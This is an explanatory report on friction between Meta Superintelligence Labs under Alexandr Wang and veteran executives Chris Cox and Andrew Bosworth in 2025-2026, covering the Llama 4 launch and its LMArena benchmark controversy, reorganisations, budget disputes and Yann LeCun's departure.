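# Friction between Meta Superintelligence Labs and Meta's veteran executives in 2025

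## Who ran Meta's AI work in 2025, and why did the leadership change?

Meta Platforms owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg founded it as Facebook in 2004 and still runs it. Its advertising business brings in more than $40 billion a quarter, according to *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025). That income pays for one of the world's larger AI programmes. In June 2025 Zuckerberg put a newcomer, the 28-year-old Alexandr Wang, in charge of it. By December several news organisations had reported that Wang disagreed with two of Meta's longest-serving executives, Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth, over what his lab should build and who should pay for it.

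The programme centres on large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn mainly by predicting text and underlie today's chatbots and agents. Meta's LLM family in early 2025 was called Llama. A frontier model is one that its maker intends to match the most capable models of the time. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run models. The Llama models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download their trained parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and offers access through its products or for a fee.

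Most of the money goes to compute. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on data centres in 2025, compared with annual capital spending of $28 billion in 2023.

### The three executives

Chris Cox joined Meta in 2005 as its thirteenth software engineer, according to his official company biography. He helped build the first News Feed, the stream of posts at the centre of Facebook. He then ran human resources, took over product management in 2008 and became chief product officer in 2014. He left in the spring of 2019, worked on climate projects, and returned in June 2020. In early 2025 he oversaw the apps and the GenAI unit, which built the Llama models.

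Andrew Bosworth, whom colleagues call Boz, joined the company in January 2006 and also worked on the original News Feed. He later ran the advertising group for five years, during which its annual revenue grew from $4 billion to $40 billion, according to Meta's *Andrew ‘Boz’ Bosworth*. In 2017 he set up the division that became Reality Labs, which makes Meta's headsets, smart glasses and "metaverse" virtual worlds. He has also been chief technology officer since Mike Schroepfer stepped down at the end of 2021. Bosworth's products used AI heavily, but the Llama teams did not report to him.

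Wang had never worked at Meta or run a leading AI lab. In 2016, as a 19-year-old student at MIT, he founded Scale AI, which produces and labels the data that other companies use to train their models. Its customers included most of the industry's leading labs, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

### Llama 4 and the end of Cox's oversight

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Maverick, the stronger of the two models that developers could download, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a range of standard tests, according to the newsletter item *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta also showed results from an early version of Behemoth, a much larger model, which beat several well-known rivals but trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those three were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Meta still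 had no reasoning model of its own in July.

The trouble began on LMArena, a website that ranks models by having people compare two answers and vote for the better one. An experimental version of Maverick, different from the one Meta had released, reached second place there. According to The Decoder (2025), LMArena's operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed the experimental model giving longer, more heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. The operators added that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. When they tested the public version, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of them already months old. A user's post included in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* showed the public version in 32nd place.

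Meta was also accused, more seriously, of training Llama 4 on the test questions themselves. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the vice-president in charge of generative AI, flatly denied it, and the LMArena data neither support nor refute it. The data do show that Meta advertised a score that the released model could not reproduce, which was enough to sour developers on the launch.

Meta then delayed Behemoth, first to June and then to "fall or later". In May the Wall Street Journal reported that senior executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team and blamed it for the lack of progress (summarised in Fortune, 2025). Meta did not comment.

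What happened to Cox is less well documented. According to CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025), published that December, people with knowledge of the matter said that he no longer oversaw the GenAI unit "after the botched release". That wording could suggest that Zuckerberg removed him at once. He did not. On 27 May, about seven weeks after the launch, Cox was still reorganising the division. In a memo that Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) described, he split it in two:

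- an AI products team under Connor Hayes, responsible for the Meta AI assistant and the AI features inside the apps
- a unit called AGI Foundations under Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel, responsible for the Llama models and for work on reasoning, multimedia and voice

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI at human level across most kinds of work. Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), Meta's long-running research lab, stayed outside both.

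Cox lost responsibility for generative AI that summer, when Wang took it over and reported directly to Zuckerberg, according to *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* (Murphy, Criddle and Hammond, 2025), published in the Financial Times in August. Meta replied that Cox "remains heavily involved" in its broader AI efforts, including the recommendation systems that choose what users see. That reply doesn't contradict the Financial Times, since recommendation systems are separate from Llama. Cox's undated biography on Meta's website does conflict with the press, as it still lists Generative AI and AI Research among his responsibilities. The biography is probably out of date, because it also seems to conflict with Zuckerberg's own memo of 30 June, which placed all of those teams under Wang.

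### How Meta hired Wang

In October 2026, Zuckerberg and Wang described Wang's hiring on *Cheeky Pint*, a podcast hosted by Stripe cofounder John Collison. Witman (2026) wrote up their account in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. Zuckerberg began asking people for advice in April 2025, shortly after the Llama 4 launch. Wang was in a staff meeting at Scale when he got a WhatsApp message asking whether he had time for a call. Zuckerberg remembers them talking for about 44 minutes.

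Within two days, Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first principle was "talent density", meaning that a lab needs only a few people if they are among the best in the field. Its second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg recalled that he was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4" and was ready to rebuild the team. For that he needed someone who could persuade top researchers to leave their jobs. In another interview that month, published in Chinese in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang said the whole deal took five or six weeks from the first call. Meta and Scale announced it on 12 June, so if both memories are right, the call came in late April.

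Both men were speaking a month after Meta had launched a popular AI product, and people tend to remember a decision as more clear-cut once it has succeeded. But Zuckerberg had given much the same reason in September 2025, when Meta had no new model to show. In an interview in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he said Meta was not on course to reach the frontier, so he decided that "we should take a step back and build a new lab." The claim that Llama 4's failure led to the overhaul therefore rests on Zuckerberg's own word. The narrower claim, that Cox lost oversight of the GenAI unit because of it, rests on CNBC's unnamed sources and on the order of events.

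To get Wang, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing the company at a little over $29 billion. The shares carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were to move to Meta. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, and his chief strategy officer, Jason Droege, became interim chief executive. Meta publicly described the purchase as a partnership to produce more training data, with Wang joining "to work on our superintelligence efforts". But Meta got no votes for nearly half of the company and hired its founder, so a large part of the price was plainly for Wang. Zuckerberg had also tried to buy at least two AI start-ups outright, Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity, but both had turned him down.

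Zuckerberg chose Wang rather than an eminent scientist because he believed Wang's contacts across the leading labs and "operational intensity" could help rebuild Meta's research organisation, according to *Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI*, a Financial Times article of June 2026. On the day of the announcement, Goldman pointed out the risk that Meta's many researchers with doctorates might not take to Wang because he was not a computer scientist.

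### Meta Superintelligence Labs, June to August 2025

On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff in a memo, which Fortune printed in full, that he was combining Meta's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). MSL included FAIR, the AI product teams and the foundations teams that built Llama, along with a new lab for the next generation of models. "Superintelligence" has no agreed definition but usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Zuckerberg's stated aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone".

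Wang became chief AI officer, a new post at Meta, and head of MSL. Nat Friedman, an AI investor and former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, joined as Wang's partner, in charge of AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg also named eleven new researchers and engineers, seven of whom had worked on OpenAI's models. He wrote that work on Llama 4.1 and 4.2 would continue while the new lab started "in parallel" and aimed to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

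Seven weeks later Wang reorganised MSL into four groups and dissolved AGI Foundations, the unit Cox had created in May. Its two leaders moved to other work within MSL. The table gives each group's task as Wang described it in a memo quoted in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025).

| Group | Task | Head |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Train and scale the largest models; explore new directions such as an "omni model" | Alexandr Wang |
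| FAIR | Long-term research, with the best ideas feeding into TBD Lab's large training runs | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun as chief scientist |
| Products and Applied Research | Bring product-focused research closer to product development; includes the assistant, voice and media teams | Nat Friedman |
| MSL Infra | Build the chip clusters, data systems and developer tools that the other groups use | Aparna Ramani |

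Journalists disagreed about who led Meta's AI groups. Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, counted Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT who had come from OpenAI, among the four group heads and had him leading "the research team as chief scientist". Reports that drew on Bloomberg's copy of the memo, including ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*, instead listed Fergus as running FAIR day to day and LeCun, FAIR's founder, as heading its long-term research. The two versions could both be right if Zhao's job spanned the groups. A Meta spokesperson supported that reading by telling the Financial Times that Zhao had been scientific lead of the superintelligence effort from the outset. Four people told the newspaper that Zhao had threatened to quit within days of arriving, and had signed papers to return to OpenAI, shortly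 before Meta named him chief AI scientist. Meta said that it had waited to name him until the team was in place.

Reports also differed on smaller points. According to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*, the New York Times reported that Daniel Gross, formerly of Safe Superintelligence, led the products group with Friedman. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* listed Frenkel alongside Ramani at MSL Infra. No report disputed that Wang led TBD Lab himself.

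In September, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said TBD Lab had "a few dozen" people, Singh reported for Reuters. The rest of MSL employed thousands. Li said the lab's name, short for "to be determined", was a placeholder that had stuck. The team sat next to Zuckerberg's desk, in an area that required a special badge. According to the Financial Times's sources, one of its first moves was to stop work on releasing Behemoth and focus on newer models.

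This was Meta's fourth AI reorganisation in six months, according to the technology publication The Information. Meta also temporarily froze most hiring in MSL. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called both steps "mundane" planning after a burst of recruitment. That is a plausible description of the freeze, but it understates the reorganisation, since the company had replaced the leadership of its most expensive project in under three months.

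### Why the appointments were unusual

Meta has usually filled its top posts from within. Fortune (2022) reported that when Sheryl Sandberg stepped down as chief operating officer in 2022, Javier Olivan, who had been at the company for 14 years, replaced her, and that Bosworth, also an insider, had succeeded Schroepfer. Meta's *Management*, the company's list of its leaders, shows that Cox joined in 2005, Bosworth in 2006, Olivan in 2007 and Li in 2008. By the summer of 2025, all four had been there for about 17 years or more, while Wang, who reported to the same man, had been there for weeks. CNBC's sources called the choice of outsiders a major change for the company.

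Wang and Friedman were newcomers to Meta's way of working more than to Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg wrote in his June memo that he and Wang had worked together for several years, and Friedman had spent the previous year on an advisory group at Meta. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Wang's leadership style had irritated some staff and that he had never managed teams across a large technology corporation. One former insider said that some recruits were frustrated by bureaucracy and by internal competition for the compute they had been promised. Meta responded that TBD Lab probably had more compute per researcher than any other lab in the industry.

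Ramani, a veteran of nearly a decade at Meta, oversaw how MSL's computing resources were allocated. CNBC presented this as a sign that Zuckerberg had not given the newcomers complete autonomy. It was a mild check at most, because Ramani, like the other group heads, reported to Wang. Cox and Bosworth did not report to Wang, and they still ran the apps and devices through which most people would use Meta's models.

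## What did Wang, Cox and Bosworth reportedly disagree about, and how was it settled?

Press reports describe four sources of friction between Wang's lab and the rest of Meta: what the new model was for, whose budget should help pay for it, who controlled the chips, and how the newcomers worked. The reports name Cox only in the dispute over the model's purpose, and Bosworth in both that dispute and the one over funding. By late 2026 Wang had built the kind of model he wanted, Bosworth had gained a large AI organisation, and Cox still ran the apps.

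### The December 2025 reports

The claims about products and money both come from a New York Times article published on 10 December 2025 and based on unnamed sources. Other outlets soon summarised it. According to Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025), Wang "privately told people he disagreed" with Cox and Bosworth in meetings that autumn. In *Reports*, an article for Sherwood News, Keegan and Molla wrote that he pushed back against what the two men wanted. He presumably argued the point with someone, but neither summary describes a meeting between all three.

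Later accounts were more dramatic. Before the end of the month, Landymore's *Zuckerberg Already Blowing Up Relationship With New Head of AI* described Wang as "clashing" with Cox. In January, Storyboard18's *Tensions rise inside Meta’s AI push as Mark Zuckerberg, Alexndr Wang clash* (2026) said Wang's whole team had clashed with Cox and Bosworth at "a key strategy meeting". Both articles retold earlier reports, so they aren't independent evidence of a confrontation.

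CNBC's own sources described considerable tension between Meta's old and new guard that December, but CNBC did not report a quarrel between Wang and either Cox or Bosworth. Later that month, according to the Wall Street Journal, Wang and Cox presented the plans for the new models to staff together. This doesn't rule out a disagreement, but it suggests they were still working together. There is fairly good evidence of a real difference over priorities, but little evidence of an open feud.

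### Products or the frontier first

Keegan and Molla wrote that Cox and Bosworth wanted Wang's team to focus on using Instagram and Facebook data to train the new model, so that it would improve Meta's feeds and advertising. Wang answered that the lab should catch up with OpenAI and Google before working on products. According to Slashdot, researchers in TBD Lab saw many Meta executives as interested only in social media, while their own ambition was "godlike A.I. superintelligence". Neither summary includes a reply from Meta on this point.

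The case for Cox and Bosworth starts with Meta's advertising business, which paid for everything else. Ad revenue was growing by more than 20% a year, which CNBC attributed largely to AI and Instagram's popularity. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors wanted better products that would hold people's attention and sell more ads, and saw superintelligence as a way to get them. Meta also had years of data on what its users watch and click, which OpenAI could not easily match.

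In June 2026, Semafor added an argument about cost. Anthropic and OpenAI sell heavy use of their models to companies, and Meta has no comparable business. Meta needs very efficient models to serve an assistant to billions of people, and pursuing more than that "could be a costly distraction".

Bosworth later made a similar argument in a July 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, summarised in *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026). He said that models had become a commodity that companies could rent, and that the real value lay in consumer products. Meta had already rented models for Vibes, its feed of AI-generated videos, which relied on Midjourney and Black Forest Labs when it launched in September 2025. The interview took place well after the reported dispute, so it cannot confirm what Bosworth told Wang, but it fits the position that the New York Times's sources attributed to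 him.

Wang could reply that better advertising did not depend on his lab. Meta already had a separate model for recommending ads, Gem, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in November 2025 that Gem had improved Meta's ad conversions that spring. But after Llama 4, Meta lacked a strong general model.

The history of Muse, Meta's AI agent, also supports Wang's position, although the account is his own. In the interview Huxiu published, he said the lab began with the model because it takes many months to build the technical systems, prepare the data, and train and refine the model. Early in 2026 he and Friedman tried OpenClaw, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user, and decided that Meta should build one. The team started in February and had a prototype within a week or two. It then spent seven months making the agent reliable, which meant listing more than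 a hundred things it should be able to do and testing and training for each. A company that rents its model has much less freedom to retrain it. If the lab had spent 2025 tuning a model for feeds and advertising, it would probably have had a poor base for this work.

In practice Zuckerberg chose Wang's order. In Witman's account, Wang recalled that Li, the finance chief, took him aside several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii at the end of 2025 to warn him that "this model has to work". She told him that if it failed, the result would be "very, very bad in financial terms". So within weeks of the reported dispute, Meta had tied its finances to the quality of the model, regardless of whether it improved the feeds.

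MSL released its first Muse model in April 2026, the agent app in September, and Muse Wonder, which Meta calls frontier-class, in October. That undercut Semafor's four-month-old forecast that Meta was unlikely ever to catch up with the leading labs. The cost argument is harder to dismiss, because popular launches do not show that a frontier model will earn Meta more than spending the same money on its existing products would.

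### The $2 billion request

According to Keegan and Molla, Meta asked Bosworth to cut $2 billion from Reality Labs' budget, and the money was to go to Wang's division. Slashdot specified that this was the proposed budget for 2026, so the division's spending may still have been set to grow from 2025, but more slowly.

The summaries also differ on Meta's reply. Slashdot reported that Meta disputed the claim, whereas Keegan and Molla reported only that Meta said the next year's budget was not final. That statement is not a denial, because a company can ask for cuts before it finalises a budget.

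A week earlier, several outlets had reported that Meta was considering cuts of up to 30% to its metaverse teams. Keegan and Molla applied the figure to all of Reality Labs, but UploadVR's *Meta CTO Responds To The Speculation* shows that it covered only the metaverse teams. Meta then confirmed that it was "shifting some of our investment from Metaverse toward AI glasses and Wearables", and said it planned no broader changes. Reality Labs also makes the glasses, so by Meta's account the money would stay in Bosworth's division. That is hard to reconcile with $2 billion moving from his division to Wang's, but Meta issued the statement before the New York Times article and may have changed its plans afterwards.

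Bosworth gave his own explanation in an Instagram Q&A. He complained that people were telling a "zero-sum" story, and said Meta could afford virtual reality, glasses and AI at the same time. He said the company asks every team each year whether it can do the same work more effectively, and spends less on a market that is growing more slowly than it expected. He called this "normal stuff". UploadVR did not quote him on the $2 billion. As recently as October, he had told staff in a memo that the metaverse "continues to be a companywide priority". Road to VR's *Meta Reportedly Reshapes Metaverse Division Amid Leadership Shifts* printed the memo in full.

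In January 2026 Meta laid off metaverse staff. IBTimes UK's *Meta Slashes Metaverse Jobs and Names Ex-Trump Adviser Dina Powell McCormick President* linked the layoffs to Zuckerberg's decision to move funds to AI research and to his request that top executives trim their 2026 budgets. If he asked several executives, the $2 billion may have been Bosworth's share of wider budget cuts rather than a transfer from one rival to another. Meta also sells its smart glasses as "AI glasses", so some of the money that reporters described as moving from the metaverse to AI could have gone to Bosworth's own products.

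The amount was small for an AI programme of this size, at less than 3% of the $70 billion to $72 billion that Meta expected to spend on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. Moving the money from Reality Labs to Wang's division would have affected Reality Labs far more.

Meta has confirmed that the metaverse teams lost funding, but no later report establishes that $2 billion of it went to Wang. Meta kept developing headsets, and in September 2026 it introduced virtual-reality glasses that weigh 100 grams and cost $1,299, along with a third generation of its Ray-Ban smart glasses, according to *Meta AI主管Alexandr Wang* (赵, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

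### Compute

No report describes Wang quarrelling with Cox or Bosworth over chips. MSL recruits did not name either executive in their reported complaints about competition for compute, and Ramani, who controlled its allocation within MSL, worked for Wang. A quarrel would not have been surprising, though, since Meta trains Gem on large clusters of the same kind of processor that language models need.

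In January 2026 Zuckerberg moved the larger decisions to a new company-wide programme called Meta Compute. He planned to build tens of gigawatts of capacity this decade and "hundreds of gigawatts or more over time", according to Axios' *Meta launches new "Meta Compute" initiative to build AI infrastructure* (2026). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Zuckerberg divided the infrastructure work between a veteran and a newcomer, according to Fortune (2026). Santosh Janardhan, Meta's long-serving head of infrastructure, kept responsibility for technical design, the company's custom chips and running its data centres. Daniel Gross, one of the summer 2025 hires, took charge of planning how much compute Meta would need years ahead, where to build it, and how to secure chips and energy. Dina Powell McCormick, the new president and vice chair, was to work with governments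 on financing and building the data centres. The arrangement gave no special role to Wang, Cox or Bosworth.

### Working methods

CNBC's sources said software development was one of the biggest points of tension between Meta's veterans and its new leaders. Product teams at Meta traditionally consulted many other groups, including design, feeds and privacy, to keep apps with billions of users reasonably uniform. Meta's engineers also relied on internal tools that weren't designed for large AI models. The new leaders, Friedman in particular, saw the process and the tools as bottlenecks. He wanted MSL to use newer software, including AI coding agents.

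The slogan for this approach was "Demo, don't memo", meaning that staff should build something that works instead of writing a document about it. The public source for the phrase is Anton Osika, chief executive of the start-up Lovable, who told a conference in October 2025 that Meta staff were using his company's tools to build internal apps. Osika had a product to promote, and his examples came from Meta's finance teams, so the quotation is weak evidence of how widely MSL itself adopted the method.

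Speed had a cost. Former employees and creators told CNBC that Meta had rushed Vibes to market without important features, such as realistic lip-synching.

TBD Lab also kept itself apart from the rest of the company. Its members were not on Workplace, the internal social network where Meta employees had traditionally shared their work, and people familiar with the lab said it operated like a separate start-up. The new methods challenged habits that Cox had helped to establish as head of the product organisation, but CNBC did not report any objection from him.

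One personnel move pointed toward cooperation. In October 2025 Vishal Shah, who had led Meta's metaverse work under Bosworth for four years, joined MSL as vice-president of AI products, working with Friedman. CNBC's sources called him a loyal lieutenant who had served as a bridge between the older apps and newer projects. Bosworth wrote that he was "pleased", though executives usually write that in such memos. The appointment made a trusted insider responsible for bringing MSL's technology into Cox's apps and the devices of Bosworth's Reality Labs, four or five months after Wang arrived.

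### Applied AI Engineering

In March 2026 Meta gave Bosworth a direct part in improving its models. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*, drawing on a memo the Wall Street Journal obtained, reported that Maher Saba, a Reality Labs vice-president, would lead a new organisation and report to Bosworth. One of its teams would build interfaces and tools, and another would handle tasks, data collection and evaluations. Together with MSL, they would create a "data engine" to speed up model improvements. Each manager could have up to 50 direct reports.

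Some outlets took this as a demotion for Wang. NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role* opened by suggesting that Zuckerberg was reducing Wang's influence, then quoted Meta sources who said that the new unit had nothing to do with his standing. Stone, the Meta spokesman, called the story "totally false" on X on 9 March and blamed an article that the Times of India had since corrected. He wrote that Wang had helped create the team, still ran MSL and TBD Lab, and had "growing not waning influence". Gairola (2026) printed the full post in *Meta Shuts Down Rumors Mark Zuckerberg Sidelined Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang*.

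Later events support Stone on the main point. In October Wang said that more than 200 researchers reported directly to him, and in late November Lichtenberg (2026) still described him as Meta's AI chief in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. Stone's claim that Wang's influence was growing is harder to test. Wang had made his name in data preparation at Scale AI, and Meta put a large part of that work under Bosworth. Wang kept control of the models but now shared responsibility for the data that went into them.

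Bosworth's unit soon caused more visible trouble than the reported arguments of 2025. Meta moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into it, many with little say, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'*. One of them called it "a gulag" to Wired. Staff were also angry about a separate project to record their keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements as training data for AI agents. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quoted a memo in which Bosworth looked forward to agents that "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them.

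On 2 June Bosworth told staff that morale was perhaps not the worst in his 20 years at the company, but was "probably up there". He compared the mood to that during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when Facebook faced public anger over the misuse of its users' data. In a memo reported by Asianet Newsable, he admitted that Meta had done "an atrocious job explaining the vision" for the reorganisation. He promised to limit managers to about 20 direct reports and to move people between teams less often. Saba told employees whom Meta had pushed into the unit that they could apply for jobs elsewhere in the company. Meta mostly continued to record employees' activity, according to Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era*.

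These admissions are better evidence than anything in the December reports because they come from the executive responsible, but they are about how Meta treated its staff, not relations between Bosworth and Wang.

Cox did not similarly return to AI development. According to Meta's biography of him, he leads Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads. No report from 2026 describes him running the AI groups again. He remained important to the AI effort mainly because his apps reach the people Meta wants to use its models.

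### Wang's complaint about Zuckerberg

The Financial Times also reported in December 2025 that Wang had told associates he found Zuckerberg's micromanagement "suffocating", according to Landymore's summary. NDTV's *Suffocating Management* (2025) added that Wang reportedly thought Zuckerberg's "tight grip" was stifling innovation and slowing the team down. Some staff, meanwhile, wondered whether Wang was out of his depth. Neither summary includes a reply from Meta or Wang, and Stone's later denial dealt with a different claim.

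The complaint is plausible because TBD Lab sat beside Zuckerberg's desk, and Bloomberg reported that he spent much of his time and energy working with the team. But the complaint was a private remark that associates passed on to a newspaper, and one frustrated remark would not prove a lasting rift. Landymore nevertheless presented it as a falling-out. He also wrote that TBD Lab had its own building, which conflicts with what the reporter for Sources saw in September.

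The two men were still working together ten months later, when they both appeared on *Muse Wonder* (2026), an episode of the Cheeky Pint podcast with a segment called "Working for Mark Zuckerberg". They were promoting a successful product, so they were unlikely to air old complaints. Resentment among other employees seems to have lasted longer. In October 2026, the Israeli newspaper Globes published *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא*, a translation of a Wall Street Journal article that credited Wang with bringing Meta back into the AI race but reported that he had angered staff along the way.

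## Why did Yann LeCun leave?

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds a different kind of AI. His main reason seems to have been a scientific disagreement with Meta, which was reorganising its AI work around LLMs. He had argued since well before Wang's arrival that LLMs would not lead to human-level intelligence. Staying probably became harder after Meta laid off staff at FAIR, the lab he had founded, and placed him below Wang.

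LeCun wanted Meta to back research that he estimated might take about a decade to mature, whereas Cox and Bosworth reportedly wanted Wang's lab to work more closely on Meta's products.

### From founding FAIR to reporting to Wang

LeCun joined the company in December 2013 as FAIR's founding director. He was already famous in his field for his work in the late 1980s developing convolutional neural networks, a design that lets computers recognise images. He ran the lab for five years and then served as chief AI scientist for seven. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

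Before Zuckerberg created MSL, LeCun reported to Cox. Afterwards he reported to Wang, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025). In July 2025 Meta named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of MSL, so two people at the company had nearly the same title. LeCun posted on LinkedIn that day to clarify his role, according to *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role* (2025).

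In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. The cuts included jobs at FAIR, Engadget reported in *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*.

On 11 November the Financial Times reported that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave and was in early talks to raise money for a start-up. He confirmed his departure on 19 November in a Threads post quoted by Engadget. He said he would stay until the end of the year and then continue a research programme he called Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI. He also said Meta would be a partner of the new company.

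LeCun gave only one reason for leaving in the post. He wrote that AMI would have uses in many industries, some of which overlap with Meta's commercial interests "but many of which do not", and that an independent company was "a way to maximize its broad impact". He did not criticise LLMs, the layoffs or Wang. He thanked Zuckerberg, Bosworth, Cox and the former technology chief Mike Schroepfer for supporting FAIR and the AMI programme. He did not thank Wang, but Wang had been at Meta for only five months and LeCun was thanking people for several years of support.

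LeCun made his sharper comments in an interview with the Financial Times, which other outlets were summarising by 5 January 2026. He was free to say more by then, but he was also raising money for a company whose appeal depends on the idea that Meta and its rivals have chosen the wrong technology. Since the November post was polite and the interview was partly a sales pitch, the best check on both is what he said before he had reason to be polite or to promote his company.

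### LLMs and world models

An LLM learns by predicting the next piece of a text. It can state that a glass pushed off a table will probably break, because people have often written about broken glasses. LeCun considers this a poor way to learn about the physical world. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argued at a Paris conference in July 2026 that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot has learned from all the text online. He accepted that LLMs are useful and good at handling sequences of symbols.

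His alternative is a "world model". In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he defined it as a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. Such a system could plan by comparing the likely results of several actions before choosing one. For example, a robot holding a full cup of water could predict that tilting the cup would spill the water.

V-JEPA (video joint embedding predictive architecture), which LeCun created at Meta, is an early step toward this. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises what an input contains. During training, the researchers hide part of a video, and the model uses the visible part to predict the embedding of the hidden part, so it does not have to reproduce every pixel. If a ball rolls behind a box, the model needs to predict that the ball will come out on the other side, but it can ignore the exact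 pattern of light on the carpet. Gizmodo contrasted the second version, V-JEPA 2, with OpenAI's video generator Sora, which has to produce the whole picture.

LeCun held these views long before Wang joined Meta. In an interview recorded before Llama 3's release in April 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he named four abilities that LLMs lacked or had only in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. His November 2025 post listed the same four as the goals of his new company. Earlier in 2025 he also said on a podcast, "We are not going to get to human-level AI by just scaling LLMs". The scientific explanation is therefore the best supported, because he was making this argument before he had a company to promote or a new boss to resent.

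LeCun's claim that LLMs "certainly can't plan" looks less plausible now that companies, including Meta, sell LLM-based agents that carry out long tasks. His narrower point about learning from the physical world is harder to judge, because world models have received less investment than LLMs.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is also a prominent critic of LLMs, agreed with LeCun that AI needs world models but called JEPA an inadequate way to build them. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he wrote that Meta had given LeCun a fairly large team for several years "with not a whole lot to show for it". If Zuckerberg saw the results the same way, he had a reasonable case for funding other work instead.

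The disagreement about LLMs also explains why LeCun could not simply side with Wang against Cox and Bosworth. LeCun thought OpenAI and Google were heading for a dead end, so he saw no use in Wang's aim of catching up with them before working on products, even though that aim sounds like a defence of research. He told the Financial Times that Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled".

### Layoffs and cautious product teams

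FAIR had been in decline before Wang arrived. Former employees told Fortune earlier in 2025 that the lab had been "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured its commercial AI teams. According to Smith, more than half of the original Llama paper's authors left within months of its publication. In November, Bloomberg reported that LeCun had struggled to get resources for his projects while Meta concentrated on models that could compete with those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

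LeCun complained that Meta did not use what its researchers produced. He told the Financial Times that his group had "a lot of new ideas and really cool stuff", but that the product teams chose what was "essentially safe and proved", and that a company that does this falls behind. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* noted that this divide began well before Llama 4. Cox was in charge of the GenAI unit then, so the complaint applies to the old leadership at least as much as to Wang.

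He also said that staying had become "politically difficult". This was stronger than anything in his November post, but it did not single out the layoffs. The layoffs came only a few weeks before the news that he was leaving, when he was already talking to investors. They may have convinced him to leave or only confirmed a decision he had already made. On the day he announced his departure, SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025) noted that he had not yet said publicly whether the turmoil at Meta was the cause.

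Landymore reports in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit* that, by LeCun's account, Zuckerberg liked the work on world models. But Zuckerberg put his new money and his best-paid recruits into a lab for LLMs. A researcher who needs people and chips has good reason to look elsewhere if his work isn't funded, and LeCun was one of the few scientists in the world who could raise a billion dollars on his reputation.

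### What LeCun said about Wang

The most widely repeated part of the interview was LeCun's description of Wang as "young" and "inexperienced", but the full remark was more balanced. LeCun said, "He learns fast, he knows what he doesn't know", but added that Wang had no experience of research, how to practise it, or what would attract or repel a researcher. This is a fair description of Wang's career at Scale AI.

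Wang was LeCun's manager on paper, but LeCun said Wang did not direct his work. Landymore quoted the start of LeCun's reply: "Alex isn't telling me what to do either." LeCun went on to say, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." The Decoder presented that second line as his view of the new reporting structure, which makes it sound like a complaint about orders from Wang.

Global Finance nonetheless wrote that LeCun "knew that it was time to move on" once Zuckerberg had put Wang in charge of AI strategy. The timing fits, since LeCun announced his departure about five months after Wang's appointment. But he does not say this in his quoted remarks, and he had objected to the strategy itself long before Wang was appointed.

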